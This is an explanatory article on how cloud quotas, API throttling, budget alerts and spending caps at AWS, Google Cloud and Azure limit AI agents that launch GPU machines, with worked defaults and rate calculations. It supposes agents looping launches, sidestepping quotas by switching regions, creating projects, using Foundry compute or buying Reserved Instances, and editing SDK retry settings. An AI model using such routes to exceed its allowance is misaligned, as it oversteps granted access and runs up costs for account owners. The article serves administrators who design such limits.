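# Cloud Service Quotas and GPU Limits as a Brake on AI Agents That Provision Infrastructure

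## What cloud quotas are and where they act on an agent's request

A cloud quota is a provider's cap on how much of a rented computing resource one customer may use. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure all cap virtual processor cores (vCPUs), graphics processors (GPUs) and many smaller resources, such as IP addresses and disk space. The caps apply to whoever acts in the customer's account, whether an engineer, a script or an AI agent. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools, here including cloud commands.

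Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fine-tune a language model and gives it cloud credentials, the keys or role that let a program act in the company's AWS account. The agent works out that the job needs GPUs and runs one command. The command asks Amazon EC2, AWS's virtual machine service, for four GPU machines, and no fewer, with 96 vCPUs each in a single region (a geographic group of data centers). It reaches AWS as a request to the management API, the interface through which customers create, change and delete resources. Before any machine starts, the request must pass a permission check, a rate check, a quota check and a capacity check. AWS's *Error codes for the Amazon EC2 API* lists the errors that each check can produce but doesn't specify the order of the checks, so the order here is the logical one.

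### From command to bill

By default, nobody may create anything in EC2 until an administrator grants the right through a policy. Rights to different resources are granted separately. In an example from AWS's *Troubleshooting API request errors*, a policy that covers instances (the virtual machines) but omits storage volumes lets its holder launch only instances that need no separate root volume. An agent that lacks a right gets the error UnauthorizedOperation. AWS can also refuse a request because of the state of the account, with the error Blocked, or PendingVerification while it is still checking a new customer.

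AWS considers who is making a request only when it checks permissions. Every later check counts usage against the account as a whole, so an agent with broad permissions shares quotas with the engineers and production systems in the same account.

The request next faces throttling, in which the provider refuses or delays API requests that arrive faster than a set rate. AWS counts requests per account and region, whether they come from an application, the command line or the web console, and returns a RequestLimitExceeded error for those over the limit. A request for four machines counts as one request, so throttling would stop this agent only if it, or something else in the account, had been sending requests in quick succession.

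AWS checks the size of the request by adding its 384 vCPUs to those already running under the same quota and comparing the total with the limit. If the limit is 256 and nothing is running, the launch fails with VcpuLimitExceeded, even though two of the four machines would fit. Google Cloud works similarly. In its example, a project has 99 machines and a quota of 100, and a request for ten more fails although there is room for one.

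A request within quota can still fail because no hardware is available. EC2 then returns InsufficientInstanceCapacity. Azure returns AllocationFailed or ZonalAllocationFailed, according to Microsoft's *Quota operations guide*. Microsoft's *Check vCPU quotas* explains that quota is permission to deploy a certain number of vCPUs or machines, capacity is the hardware actually there, and Azure checks them separately. However, skills.sh's *Azure Quotas* (2026), a set of instructions for coding agents, equates quotas with "Resource Availability". An agent does need quota to deploy anything, but having it doesn't guarantee that a machine is available.

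An agent can sometimes get past a shortage by waiting or trying another machine type, but an exhausted quota stays exhausted until somebody deletes machines or obtains a higher limit.

If the request passes all four checks, the machines start and charges begin. The checks apply to requests, so a machine that is already running does not go through them again. None of the checks detects whether the fine-tuning job has started or finished.

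### What a quota counts, and at what level

Google Cloud distinguishes three types of quota. An allocation quota caps how much of a resource can exist or run at once, such as the number of virtual machines in a project; "quota" without an adjective usually means this type. A rate quota caps use over a period, and providers enforce it on API calls by throttling. A concurrent quota caps operations in progress, which matters because some requests to create machines on Google Cloud can take as long as an hour.

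Rate quotas free up as time passes. Google's per-minute quotas use a rolling window, and its daily quotas reset at midnight Pacific Time. Allocation quotas free up only when resources are released, so a machine that an agent launched in March and left running still counts against the quota in October.

Unlike adjustable quotas, fixed system limits cannot be changed by a request to the provider. Google gives maximum file sizes as an example. AWS calls such limits service constraints, and *REL01-BP01 Aware of service quotas and constraints* gives the example of a type of disk volume that cannot grow beyond 16 TB. These limits affect how an engineer designs a system but do little to limit how many machines an agent can start.

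How much a quota restrains an agent depends on the level at which the provider counts usage. AWS sets quotas per account and, unless it notes otherwise, per region. It warns that a new or little-used account may have less than the published default. Within a region, separate quotas cover different instance families, which are groups of machine types such as AWS's P family of GPU machines. In Azure, a new machine must fit within both the vCPU quota for its family and a total vCPU quota for the region, each set per subscription (Azure's counterpart of an account). Azure also counts the cores of deallocated machines, so an agent recovers no quota by shutting machines down without deleting them.

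Google Cloud counts most quotas per project, its own unit of account, and most compute quotas per region. For its newer GPU machines, it counts GPUs instead of vCPUs. According to its list of Compute Engine quotas, a project needs H100 quota but no vCPU quota to run machines with Nvidia's H100 chip. New accounts and projects also have a quota on total GPUs across all regions, and some have a similar global quota on vCPUs. In Google's example, a project with 48 vCPUs left in one region but 32 left under the global quota can launch only 32.

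That global figure limits an agent's total use across regions. Where quotas are only regional, an agent that has used up its quota in one region can send the same command to another and start from zero, if its permissions allow it. Similarly, use in one Google Cloud project doesn't count against another's quota, so an agent that can create projects could in principle multiply its allowance, though Google limits how many projects each user or service account (an identity for software) may create. Azure is looser, and Microsoft's *Manage and increase quotas and limits for resources with Azure Machine Learning* lists the number of subscriptions allowed in one organization's directory as unlimited.

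Shared counting also causes a problem inside a single account, because the provider refuses any request that would exceed the limit, whoever sends it and however important it is. AWS describes a quota on one family of instances running out just as a service tries to add machines to handle a surge in traffic. If an agent's forgotten experiment has used up that quota, the provider refuses the production service's request while the experiment keeps running.

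### Why providers set quotas

Google Cloud's stated reasons for quotas are mostly about protecting other customers. It cites fairness, reducing spikes in use and preventing services from being overloaded, and adds that quotas help customers manage their own resources. AWS's *Request throttling for the Amazon EC2 API* gives similar reasons for rate limits, which it says protect performance and ensure fair use for all EC2 customers. On this account, a quota protects shared hardware from overuse by any one user, and any money it saves that user is a side effect.

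AWS and Microsoft also describe quotas as protection against unwanted provisioning and spending. AWS's reliability guidance calls them "operational guardrails" against accidentally provisioning more than the customer needs. AWS's older *Service Limits* (2020) also named protection against malicious actions meant to increase the customer's bill. The first reason Microsoft's page on Azure Machine Learning gives for quotas is "to prevent budget overruns due to fraud", and the second is to stay within Azure's capacity. Microsoft's *Manage and increase quotas for resources with Azure AI Foundry* recommends that administrators use quotas to control costs.

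Microsoft is less clear about whose money its quotas are meant to protect. The Machine Learning page calls a quota "a credit limit on Azure resources", and a credit limit ordinarily protects the lender. If a fraudster opens an account with a stolen card and runs GPUs for a week, the provider is left with the unpaid bill, whereas a customer whose credentials are stolen gets the bill, at least at first. The same quota limits both bills, but a provider that sets it to limit its own losses has no particular reason to choose a number that the customer could afford.

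Two of the three providers therefore state that limiting a customer's loss is a purpose of their quotas. The quotas do this only indirectly, because the providers set them in vCPUs, GPUs and machines rather than money, and no default is based on how much a given customer is prepared to lose.

### Quotas, budget alerts and spending caps

A quota counts units running at once. It takes no account of how long they run. If Q is a quota in vCPUs, p the hourly price of one vCPU and t the number of hours until somebody stops the machines, the charge for those vCPUs can reach

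Q × p × t

and the quota fixes only the first factor. Four machines left on for an hour and four machines left on for a 30-day month use exactly the same quota; the second bill is 720 times the first. A quota thus limits the speed at which an account can lose money in a given region and machine family, and leaves the total to depend on how soon someone notices.

Budget alerts are meant to help customers notice when spending passes a set sum, but they don't stop the spending themselves. Google Cloud's *Create, edit, or delete budgets and budget alerts* describes emails sent when actual or forecast costs cross a chosen percentage of the budget. A customer can also route the alerts to its own program, which might switch off billing for the whole project. This works only if someone has already built the program and given it the necessary permissions.

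A spending cap blocks further use once spending reaches a set amount. *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* (Nambi, 2026) announced a public preview of such a cap in Google's billing console on July 28, 2026. It would do little about the agent's four GPU machines if they ran on Google Cloud, because it does not cover Compute Engine, the service that rents out virtual machines. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* lists the eligible services as the Gemini API, the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform (formerly Vertex AI), Cloud Run and Cloud Run functions, with more to follow in later releases. Each cap covers one service in one project for one calendar month. When a cap is reached, Google pauses only new usage, and persistent resources such as compute and storage stay active and continue to accrue charges. The cap also lifts automatically when the next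 month begins, so a looping agent that nobody has fixed could then resume spending.

Unlike quotas, alerts and caps depend on cost data, which arrives late. Google Cloud says actual costs are typically available within a day but can take more than 24 hours to appear on billing reports. Nambi describes a delay of hours. To get around the delay, Google's caps use a faster estimate based on list prices for some services, and Nambi says caps on AI services trigger within minutes of reaching the threshold. Enforcement is still not instant, and the customer pays for any spending over the cap.

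AWS has the same problem. In *Charges exceed budget notifications by multiples*, a thread on AWS's question-and-answer forum, a reply quotes AWS documentation warning that a customer may exceed the budget threshold before the notice goes out, because AWS bills for usage some time after it occurs. The length of this delay is harder to determine because the quotation gives no number of hours. A reply in *How to trigger GCP budget alerts on daily basis*, on a Google developer forum, quotes a similar warning that programs that shut services down when they receive a budget notice do not guarantee that spending stays within the budget. The quoted advice is that customers with limited funds should set the budget below the amount they have.

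With a 24-hour delay, the agent's four machines would have run for two days, or 192 machine-hours, before the full cost of their first day appeared on a billing report, and an email that arrives on a Saturday may go unread until Monday. The quota check needs no billing data, because the provider only compares two counts when it receives the request, and it refuses a launch that would exceed the quota before the launch costs anything. Until the spending is known, the quota may be the only one of these controls in force, and it limits the rate of spending but doesn't stop it. How much loss do these limits prevent when an agent misjudges a task, repeats a launch in a loop, or follows instructions from someone who has stolen the credentials?

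## Default vCPU and GPU quotas at AWS, Google Cloud and Azure

In a new AWS account, the agent's request for four GPU machines would fail the quota check because the published default for every GPU family is zero. A default quota is the value a provider publishes or assigns before anyone asks for a change. The provider checks each request against the applied quota, which is the value in force for one account in one region. The applied quota can be lower than the default in an account with little history, and far higher in one that has run GPU jobs for years.

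Default quotas are therefore a good guide to what an agent can launch only in a new account. A company that already trains models has probably obtained a higher GPU quota, which an agent working there can use.

### AWS

AWS's *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2* lists ten quotas for On-Demand Instances, which customers rent at list price without a commitment. AWS's *Spot Instance quotas* lists eight more for Spot Instances, which are cheaper, but AWS can interrupt them. The figures below are vCPUs per account and region, as AWS listed them in August 2026 for On-Demand and July 2026 for Spot. The nine Standard families share one quota, G and VT share another, and every other family has its own.

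| Instance family | On-Demand default | Spot default |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (A, C, D, H, I, M, R, T, Z) | 5 | 5 |
| P (GPUs) | 0 | 0 |
| G and VT (GPUs and video hardware) | 0 | 0 |
| Trn, Inf (AWS's own AI chips) | 0 | 0 |
| DL, F, X | 0 | 0 |
| HPC, High Memory | 0 | none listed |

The On-Demand figures come from the edition of the guide for the AWS European Sovereign Cloud, and AWS warns that its documentation can vary by region. However, the edition for China had the same figures in June 2026, as did a list of 230 EC2 quotas on the third-party site AWS Fundamentals in May.

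AWS's *Amazon EC2 FAQs* lists two vCPUs for a "large" machine, four for an "xlarge" and eight for a "2xlarge". With a quota of five vCPUs in a region, a new account can run two large machines or one xlarge, but not a 2xlarge.

Within each quota, AWS adds up vCPUs regardless of a machine's family, size or generation. AWS explains that a customer with a P quota of 64 vCPUs can switch between types of P machine without requesting an increase, as long as the total stays within 64. The quota doesn't depend on the number or age of the GPUs, so an agent could use the same allowance for old chips or much more powerful ones. But a quota of 64 is too small for the 96-vCPU machines in the agent's original request.

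An On-Demand quota counts only running instances, not those that are pending (still starting), stopping, stopped or hibernated. An agent that stops its instances can therefore launch others in their place, but it may then lack the quota to restart the first ones. An agent that checks its usage right after a launch may see a figure that is too low, because pending instances don't count.

Capacity Reservations, which hold machines for a customer's later use, count toward the quota even when nothing is running on them. If an agent reserves capacity for a job and then abandons the job, the reservation keeps using quota, and a list of running instances won't show why the quota is full.

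Spot quotas also count requests that AWS has not yet fulfilled. An agent that keeps submitting Spot requests during a shortage can fill its quota without getting any machines, and then get the error "Max spot instance count exceeded". If an agent terminates Spot machines without cancelling the underlying requests, those requests keep counting until EC2 detects the terminations and closes them.

Separate quotas can leave a job half provisioned. Suppose the agent, working in a new account, scales down its plan to one ordinary machine for preparing the data and one small GPU machine for training. AWS launches the ordinary machine, an m5.xlarge, because its four vCPUs fit within the Standard quota of 5. The GPU machine, a g4dn.xlarge, also has four vCPUs, but they count against the G and VT quota of 0, so AWS refuses the launch. Requesting it as a Spot Instance doesn't help because the Spot quota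 for G and VT instances is also 0. AWS keeps billing for the m5.xlarge while the agent works out what to do.

A user on AWS's question-and-answer forum got the same refusal for an older G machine. The error message in *i need more vcpu for g2.2xlarg* gives a "current vCPU limit of 0" for the "instance bucket", the group of instance families that share the quota. AWS sets no combined limit across families on top of these quotas. It says it dropped its overall limit on instances when it began counting vCPUs.

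Other ways of obtaining the hardware have separate quotas. AWS Fundamentals lists 0 for every type of Dedicated Host (a whole physical server for one customer) and 0 for Capacity Blocks (GPU machines booked for a set period). The zeros for Dedicated Hosts appear to be fairly new, since *AWS EC2 On-Demand Instance Limits* (2019), by the software company Cloudsoft, reported a limit of about two hosts for each of 18 types.

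Reserved Instances, which commit the customer to pay for a machine over a long term in return for a discount, are the exception among these routes because, according to AWS, the vCPU quotas don't apply to buying them. The default limit on the AWS Fundamentals list is 20 new Reserved Instances a month. An agent with permission to make purchases could therefore commit a new account to paying for machines it has no quota to run.

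### Older AWS figures and the accounts that don't match them

The same FAQ contradicts the table above. In July 2026 it still listed a default of 1,152 vCPUs for Standard instances and 128 each for the F, G, Inf, P and X families. In *Vcpu limit in ec2 instances*, a forum user whose console showed a limit of 5 asked whether that or 1,152 was right. The reply calculated how many machines 1,152 vCPUs would allow but did not answer the question.

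The higher figures date from 2019, when AWS replaced separate limits on each instance type with limits on vCPUs. Cloudsoft recorded the same 1,152 and 128 in AWS's documentation that autumn. The FAQ still describes the change as under way, and its table has no row for Trn, DL or HPC instances, so it appears to be out of date. The 5 and 0 in the user guide are the better figures for a new account.

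Even in 2019, the published defaults were a poor guide to what accounts received. Cloudsoft switched one fairly new account, which had never run an instance, to the new limits and found a Standard quota of 5. Another of its accounts, also lightly used, received 4,032 vCPUs for Standard instances, 920 for G and 804 for P. It seemed to Cloudsoft that the new limits depended on an account's old limits and past usage.

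The agent's original request, four machines with 96 vCPUs each, needs 384 vCPUs. With a P quota of 0, the agent can't launch any of them. The old default of 128 would allow one machine but not all four. In the account with a quota of 804, the agent could make the full request twice, using 768 vCPUs, but not a third time.

At the other extreme, *New AWS India account*, a forum post from May 2026, reports an applied quota of 1 vCPU. AWS refused the user's request for a t3.micro, a small machine in its free tier, because a t3.micro needs two vCPUs. An agent could make the same mistake if it planned from the general size table in AWS's FAQ, which gives a "micro" machine one vCPU but warns that some types differ. The post describes one user's experience, and AWS publishes no default of 1, but it is consistent with AWS's warning, repeated in the forum's reply, that new accounts may have less than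 the default.

AWS support staff told Cloudsoft that its quota of 5 reflected the account's short history of use, and that such limits make a large bill from a sudden spike in usage less likely. AWS gives the same explanation on a help page about new accounts. A quota based on past use protects new customers more than established companies, where an agent's mistake can use a quota that has grown over years.

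### Google Cloud

Google Cloud publishes no general default for its main CPU and GPU quotas. It says that quotas vary by project, that free-trial projects have limited quotas, and that a project's quotas may rise as it uses more. The table below therefore gives the types of quota and their scope, based on Google's undated list, which already covers machines with Nvidia's GB300 chips.

| Quota | Scope | Published default |
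|---|---|---|
| CPUs, shared by N1 and E2 machines | One region | None |
| CPUs of another family, such as N2 or N4 | One region | None |
| CPUs (all regions), in some new accounts and projects | All regions together | None |
| GPUs of one model, such as H100 or L4 | One region | None |
| GPUs (all regions) | All regions together | None |
| Preemptible CPUs and GPUs, including Spot | One region | None |
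| VM instances, running or not | One region | Ten times the regular CPU quota |

E2 and N1 machines share one CPU quota, so an agent that has used it all on E2 machines can't start an N1 machine. The agent could still start an N2 machine, which has a separate quota, if that quota is above zero.

CPU and GPU quotas count running machines and reservations. Stopping a machine frees its share of these quotas, as on AWS, but the machine still counts toward the VM instance quota. That quota is ten times the regular CPU quota, so an agent is more likely to reach it by leaving many small stopped machines behind than by running a few large ones.

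The exemption from CPU quota for H100 machines applies to all of Google's newer GPU machine types (A2, A3, A4, A4X, G2 and G4). It doesn't cover older GPUs, such as the T4 or V100, which an agent can add to an N1 machine only if it has quota for both the machine's vCPUs and the GPUs. Google doesn't give a reason, but the likely one is that the newer types come with a fixed number of GPUs and vCPUs, so a limit on the GPUs already limits the vCPUs. Because of the exemption, an administrator can't stop an agent from creating an H100 machine by keeping the CPU quota small.

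On Google Cloud, the global quota, GPUs (all regions), is the one most likely to stop a first GPU launch. Google publishes no value for it, but users have reported finding it at 0, which blocks every GPU launch in the project.

Suppose a company wants to run one A3 machine with eight H100 GPUs in us-central1. Google grants it a regional quota of eight H100s, but its global GPU quota is still 0 because nobody requested an increase. The agent's launch passes the regional check and fails the global one. Trying another region won't help, because the global quota applies there too. Google tells customers to request both quotas, and an agent that reads only the regional one would wrongly conclude that it had enough.

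The newest chips may have no standard quota to request. Google lists the standard quota as "Not available" for machines with GB300, GB200, B200 and H200 chips. It lists quotas only for committed use, under which the customer promises to buy a minimum amount, and for preemptible machines, which include Spot machines. An agent that launches H100 machines on demand therefore can't move to a newer chip just by changing the name of the machine type.

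Spot machines use a project's standard quota until someone requests a separate preemptible quota for the project. After that, they can use only the preemptible quota and can't go back to the standard one. For example, if a project with a standard quota of eight L4 GPUs in a region obtains a preemptible quota of two, its Spot machines can use only two GPUs instead of up to eight. The project's total allowance rises to ten, because on-demand machines can still use the standard eight. An administrator could use this to confine an agent to a few interruptible machines, but only if the agent can't also launch on-demand machines.

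### Azure

Microsoft's general list of Azure limits puts the starting quota at 20 cores per region and 20 for each machine family, such as the D series. Spot machines have a separate quota, also listed as 20. The list is undated, but one of its notes refers to March 2026 as a future date, so the figures may be from early 2026 or earlier.

| Quota, per subscription and region | General default | Enterprise Agreement default |
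|---|---|---|
| All standard cores together | 20 | 350 |
| Cores in one machine series | 20 | 350 |
| GPU series | No separate figure; varies by series | No separate figure |
| All Spot cores together | 20 | No separate figure |

Microsoft's operations guide confirms that pay-as-you-go subscriptions start with 20 cores per region, and that subscriptions under an Enterprise Agreement, a contract for large organizations, start with 350 in total and 350 in each family. According to the general list, defaults also vary by series, so a pay-as-you-go customer may not be able to run 20 cores of GPU machines. Microsoft says it keeps the default at 20 "for security", to prevent large deployments.

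Each family has the same default quota as the whole region, so a customer who uses more than one family reaches the regional limit first. Suppose a pay-as-you-go subscription is running a 16-core D-series machine and the agent requests an eight-core F-series machine. The new machine fits within the unused F-series quota of 20 cores, but Azure refuses to launch it because the regional total would reach 24, above the regional limit of 20.

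Azure counts the D-series machine's cores against the quota until somebody deletes the machine, so shutting it down would not free them. AWS and Google Cloud would free the cores when the machine stopped. An agent that has learned to make room by stopping idle machines on AWS will therefore fail on Azure, where it would have to delete them, which is harder to undo.

Under an Enterprise Agreement, the default quota of 350 cores covers part of the agent's original plan. Four 96-core machines would need 384 cores, but three would need only 288. If the subscription's quota for the GPU series is also 350, an agent that requests the machines one at a time gets three, and a training job that needs four waits while those three run.

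Azure has a separate quota for Spot cores, so a pay-as-you-go customer can in principle run 20 standard and 20 Spot cores in the same region. For Standard instances, AWS allows 5 on-demand and 5 Spot vCPUs. An administrator who checks only the non-Spot quota in either cloud will see half of what an agent could launch.

Azure's machine-learning services have a compute quota separate from the one for ordinary virtual machines. Microsoft's *Manage and increase quotas for hub resources (classic)* covers older, hub-based projects in Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications. The default for these projects is 24 to 300 dedicated cores per region, depending on the subscription, and specialized GPU families may start at 0. A further limit caps total compute resources in a region at 500.

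An agent that has used up its 20 ordinary cores may thus have at least 24 more available through Foundry, and may use them without requesting a virtual machine. Deploying an open model from the catalog uses this quota, and so does building a vector index, which lets a program search documents by meaning. An agent with access to Foundry can therefore provision hardware even if it has no right to create virtual machines.

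According to Microsoft, besides setting quotas, Azure blocks some machine types based on the kind of subscription, and trial and student subscriptions face more of these restrictions than enterprise ones. A subscription can therefore have unused quota in a region for a machine family it isn't allowed to deploy there. Raising the quota doesn't remove the restriction, so the customer has to request access from Microsoft separately.

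### Finding out the applied quota before a launch

An agent can avoid some failed launches by first checking the quotas that apply to its account, not just the defaults. AWS has one command for the defaults (list-aws-default-service-quotas) and another for the account's quotas (list-service-quotas). AWS's *Viewing service quotas* notes that the Service Quotas console also displays both. In the Indian account with 1 vCPU, an agent that checked only the defaults would wrongly expect to be able to launch a t3.micro. In an older account, it could tell its user that GPU machines were unavailable when the account's quota had room for hundreds more vCPUs.

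Azure applies both regional and VM-family vCPU quotas, so checking only one line of its usage report can be misleading. In a sample report from Microsoft, a subscription is using 29 of its 100 regional vCPUs, including 8 of its 100 DSv3-family vCPUs. That leaves 92 in the family quota but only 71 in the regional quota, so a request for 80 more DSv3 vCPUs would fail.

At Google Cloud, a quota of zero may not appear in the console. *Automatically-generated 0-value compute quotas*, a post on a Google developer forum by the user jwrackware, describes looking for an N4 quota in us-west4 and finding none listed. When jwrackware tried to launch a machine, the launch failed with an error that gave the limit as 0. A zero quota then appeared in the console, as if the failed launch had created it. Another person replied that the limit had probably been 0 all along and that the console doesn't list every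 combination of resource and region in advance. That person called this a bug and promised to report it.

The user jwrackware maintains software that sometimes chooses machine types for customers automatically, much as an agent would. The user asked how such a program could tell beforehand that a quota was zero, and the thread has no answer. A missing entry is therefore only weak evidence that a launch is allowed.

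The console can also show the wrong limit while Google is changing a default, because these changes take effect gradually. In Google's example, a quota on firewall rules rises from 200 to 300, and the console may already show 300 while the limit in force is still 200. During such a change, Google recommends checking with its command-line tool, which an agent would probably be using anyway.

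## Request throttling by the cloud's management API

An agent looks up quotas and launches machines by sending requests to the provider's management API, and the provider limits the rate of these requests. AWS and Azure use a token bucket, an algorithm that allows a short burst of requests and then limits the sender to a steady rate. Google Cloud uses a simpler limit on the number of requests per minute.

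A token here is a permit to make a request, unlike a language model's tokens, which are the fragments of text that the model reads and writes. An agent may generate hundreds of text tokens to compose one launch command, but the command still counts as a single request.

AWS illustrates the algorithm with DescribeHosts, a request that lists a customer's Dedicated Hosts. A full bucket holds 100 tokens and each request removes one, so a program can send 100 requests in one second before AWS refuses any more. AWS adds 20 tokens every second, so the program can then continue at 20 requests a second or wait five seconds for a full bucket. AWS discards tokens that arrive when the bucket is full, so a program can't send more than 100 requests at once, however long it has been idle.

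If a full bucket holds B tokens, r tokens arrive each second and each request costs one, the provider accepts at most

B + r × t

requests in t seconds, because a program can use only the tokens that were there at the start and those that have arrived since. For DescribeHosts that makes 1,300 requests in the first minute and 72,100 in the first hour. Over a few seconds the size of the bucket matters most, but over an hour the refill rate decides nearly everything.

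### The limits at the three providers

AWS limits each API action separately. RunInstances, the action that launches EC2 machines, has two token buckets. One counts requests and the other counts machines, so a request for 250 machines takes one token from the first and 250 from the second. The table shows the default values from AWS's March 2026 documentation, which AWS still listed in May. Customers can ask AWS to raise them.

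| Limit on creating machines | Counted per | Bucket size | Refill |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, launch requests | Account and region | 5 | 2 per second |
| AWS, machines launched | Account and region | 1,000 | 2 per second |
| Azure Resource Manager, write requests | Caller, subscription and region | 200 | 10 per second |
| Azure compute service, requests to create a machine | Subscription and region | 1,500 | 500 per minute |
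| Google Cloud, write requests | Project and region | Not published | Resets every minute |

Azure can throttle a request at two stages. The first, described in Microsoft's *Understand how Azure Resource Manager throttles requests*, is Resource Manager, the service that receives all management requests. Each service principal (Azure's term for a software identity) has its own limit there, and all the service principals in a subscription share another limit 15 times as large. The request then goes to the compute service. Its limits, listed in Microsoft's *Compute throttling limits*, apply to the whole subscription in a region, regardless of who sends the requests.

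Some Azure subscriptions may still have the older limit of 1,200 write requests an hour for each caller. Microsoft began replacing it in 2024 and says every subscription will eventually move to the new limit, which refills at a rate of 36,000 write requests an hour. Free and trial customers may get less.

According to Google Cloud's *Compute Engine rate quotas and system limits*, the Compute Engine API counts requests in fixed one-minute intervals. A project that uses up its quota at 10:00:15 has to wait until 10:01:00. Google's general guide describes per-minute quotas as a rolling window, but the Compute Engine page is more specific. With fixed intervals, a program can send twice its quota within a few seconds by using one full allowance just before the minute ends and another just after. Google publishes no default for the write quota that covers creating a machine, and customers have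 to look up their own value.

Google also limits how many operations may be in progress at once. Google Cloud's *Compute Engine concurrent operation quotas* lists a default of 500 per project and region for each type of operation, with some exceptions. One is creating a machine, which has a different default that the page doesn't give. A program that exceeds the concurrent limit gets the same error reason, rateLimitExceeded, as one that sends requests too fast. Waiting a minute helps only if the program sent requests too fast, because the number of operations in progress falls only when one finishes. An agent can tell the two errors apart by the details in the API response, which include CONCURRENT_OPERATIONS_QUOTA_EXCEEDED if too many operations are in progress.

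### How many machines a loop could create

Suppose a bug in the agent's script makes it call RunInstances over and over in one AWS region, and neither quota nor capacity stands in the way. If the buckets start full and each request asks for k machines, the number launched in t seconds is at most the smaller of

k × (5 + 2t) and 1,000 + 2t

The first expression comes from the bucket that counts requests, the second from the one that counts machines.

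| Machines per request | First minute | First hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 125 | 7,205 |
| 4, as in the agent's original command | 500 | 8,200 |
| As many as the buckets allow | 1,120 | 8,200 |

A single request can launch 1,000 machines immediately, while a script that asks for one at a time gets five. Over an hour, large requests gain the agent little because both buckets refill at the same rate. These figures are for one region, and a script that ran in ten regions could launch ten times as many machines.

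On Azure, a script that uses one identity and creates one machine per request could create 800 machines in the first minute, limited by Resource Manager, and 31,500 in the first hour, limited by the compute service. Azure also accepts only 1,000 changes to network resources every five minutes. If the script creates a separate network interface for each machine, this limit reduces the hourly total to about 12,000. The same calculation isn't possible for Google Cloud without a published write quota.

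In practice an allocation quota would usually stop the loop much sooner. A new AWS account has room for two small machines. Even in the account where Cloudsoft found a P quota of 804 vCPUs, eight 96-vCPU GPU machines would fill the quota. A script requesting them one at a time would get five immediately and the other three within two seconds, so throttling would barely delay it. The delay is longer with small machines: filling the same account's Standard quota of 4,032 vCPUs with two-vCPU machines, one per request, would take about 17 minutes, during which somebody might notice.

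Throttling therefore works best against loops of small calls. For example, a script that keeps creating storage volumes on AWS can make 100 at once but only five a second after that. Throttling is much less effective against one large, expensive call, because the number of tokens used doesn't depend on price. Launching a machine with eight GPUs uses as many tokens as launching the smallest machine. The agent's original request for four GPU machines needs one request token and four machine tokens, and AWS replaces all of them within two seconds. If the quota allowed it, one request could launch 1,000 of those machines, with 96,000 vCPUs in total.

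Google Cloud and Azure also let customers create many machines with one request. Google Cloud's *About bulk creation of VMs* describes an operation that checks quota and capacity before creating a whole group. Google Cloud counts this as one request against the rate limit, whereas creating the machines individually takes one request per machine. Azure customers can create and manage machines together in groups called scale sets. Azure's compute service accepts a burst of 375 requests for new scale sets, then 125 a minute.

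Purchases can be worse than launches, because the customer can't cancel the cost by shutting down resources. The AWS bucket for buying Reserved Instances holds five requests and refills at five a second, so a loop that bought one per request could use up the default monthly allowance of 20 in three seconds.

### Automatic retries

An agent may never learn that the provider throttled it, because the software it uses often retries without reporting the first refusal. AWS advises customers whose launches fail with RequestLimitExceeded to retry with exponential backoff, in which a program waits longer, on average, after each successive failure.

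AWS's software development kits (SDKs), the code libraries through which programs call its services, do this automatically. AWS's *Retry behavior* gives the wait after a throttling error, in seconds, as

random(0, 1) × min(20, 2ⁿ)

where n is 0 for the first retry, 1 for the second and so on. The first wait is thus anything up to one second and the second anything up to two. By default an SDK makes three attempts in all, so its retries add 1.5 seconds on average and never more than three. The random factor, known as jitter, spreads out the retries of programs that AWS refused at the same moment, which would otherwise all return at the same moment too.

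The first wait before retrying a launch request averages half a second, which is just long enough for a new token to arrive. If nothing else in the account uses that token, the retry succeeds, and the agent sees a slightly slower launch than usual. A loop that waits and retries can still launch two machines a second for as long as it runs.

The SDKs limit their own retries with another token bucket on the customer's side. It holds 500 tokens, and each retry after a throttling error takes five, which the SDK returns if the retry succeeds. About 100 failed retries in quick succession would empty the bucket, after which the SDK reports errors immediately. The bucket never blocks a first attempt, so a script that ignores errors and makes a new call on each pass through its loop can keep sending requests after the bucket is empty.

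AWS made these settings the default on November 10, 2026, although availability varies by SDK and tool. Until then, according to AWS, the Python SDK and the AWS command-line tool, both obvious choices for a coding agent, defaulted to an older mode with no standard limit on retries. Users can still switch back to that mode with one environment variable and raise the number of attempts with another. An adaptive mode slows down first attempts as well as retries once AWS starts to refuse requests. AWS suggests it for programs that send many requests to a single resource, including AI workloads. All these settings apply on the machine where the agent runs, and an agent with command-line access could change them, so they aren't a reliable restraint.

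When Azure throttles a request, it returns error code 429 and a Retry-After value, which is the number of seconds to wait before trying again. A request sent sooner is rejected with a new waiting time. Some of Azure's SDKs can retry automatically.

Retries help only when waiting solves the problem. The list of throttling errors that AWS SDKs retry includes RequestLimitExceeded but not VcpuLimitExceeded, the error for an exhausted quota.

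### Effects on other users of the account

Because AWS counts all users' requests together, an agent in a launch loop can take most of the two request tokens that arrive each second. If a production service in the same account and region then tries to add machines, AWS may refuse the request with RequestLimitExceeded even though plenty of quota is left. The service's SDK will retry, but it has to compete with the loop for every new token and may give up after three attempts. The agent can cause this without launching anything, because AWS takes a token for each request, presumably including those it refuses for lack of quota.

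Checking on machines can have the same effect. An agent that repeatedly asks AWS to list all instances, without a filter or paging, draws on a bucket of 50 requests that refills at 10 a second, and monitoring software in the account may depend on that bucket too. Adding a filter moves the request to a larger bucket, which holds 100 requests and refills at 20 a second. AWS also advises waiting, for example a few minutes, before checking whether a new machine is running.

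On AWS, a launch loop doesn't prevent an engineer from terminating machines, because TerminateInstances has its own buckets. The one that counts machines refills ten times as fast as the matching bucket for launches, so once the engineer has stopped the loop, terminating the 8,200 machines from the example would take about six minutes if each request covered many machines. The web console also has its own bucket for most requests that read data, so the engineer can probably still see what is running.

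In Google Cloud's older set of quotas, requests to create, modify and delete machines share one per-minute quota in each region. The newer set similarly puts most write requests under one quota. A looping agent could therefore use up the requests that an engineer needs to delete the machines it has just created. The engineer would have to wait for the next minute and send the delete requests before the loop used up the quota again, or revoke the agent's credentials first. Google Cloud counts each project's requests separately, so giving the agent its own project would keep it from using up other projects' quotas.

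Giving an agent its own service principal on Azure offers only partial protection. The agent then has a separate bucket at Resource Manager, but it still shares the compute service's allowance for creating machines with the rest of the subscription. At ten requests a second, it could send 600 a minute, while the compute service replaces only 500 tokens a minute. If the buckets start full, one looping agent would use up the subscription's allowance in a region after about 13 minutes. Azure counts deletions separately, so other users could still remove machines, but they would have to compete with the agent to create any.

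## GPU shortages that stop a launch before the quota does

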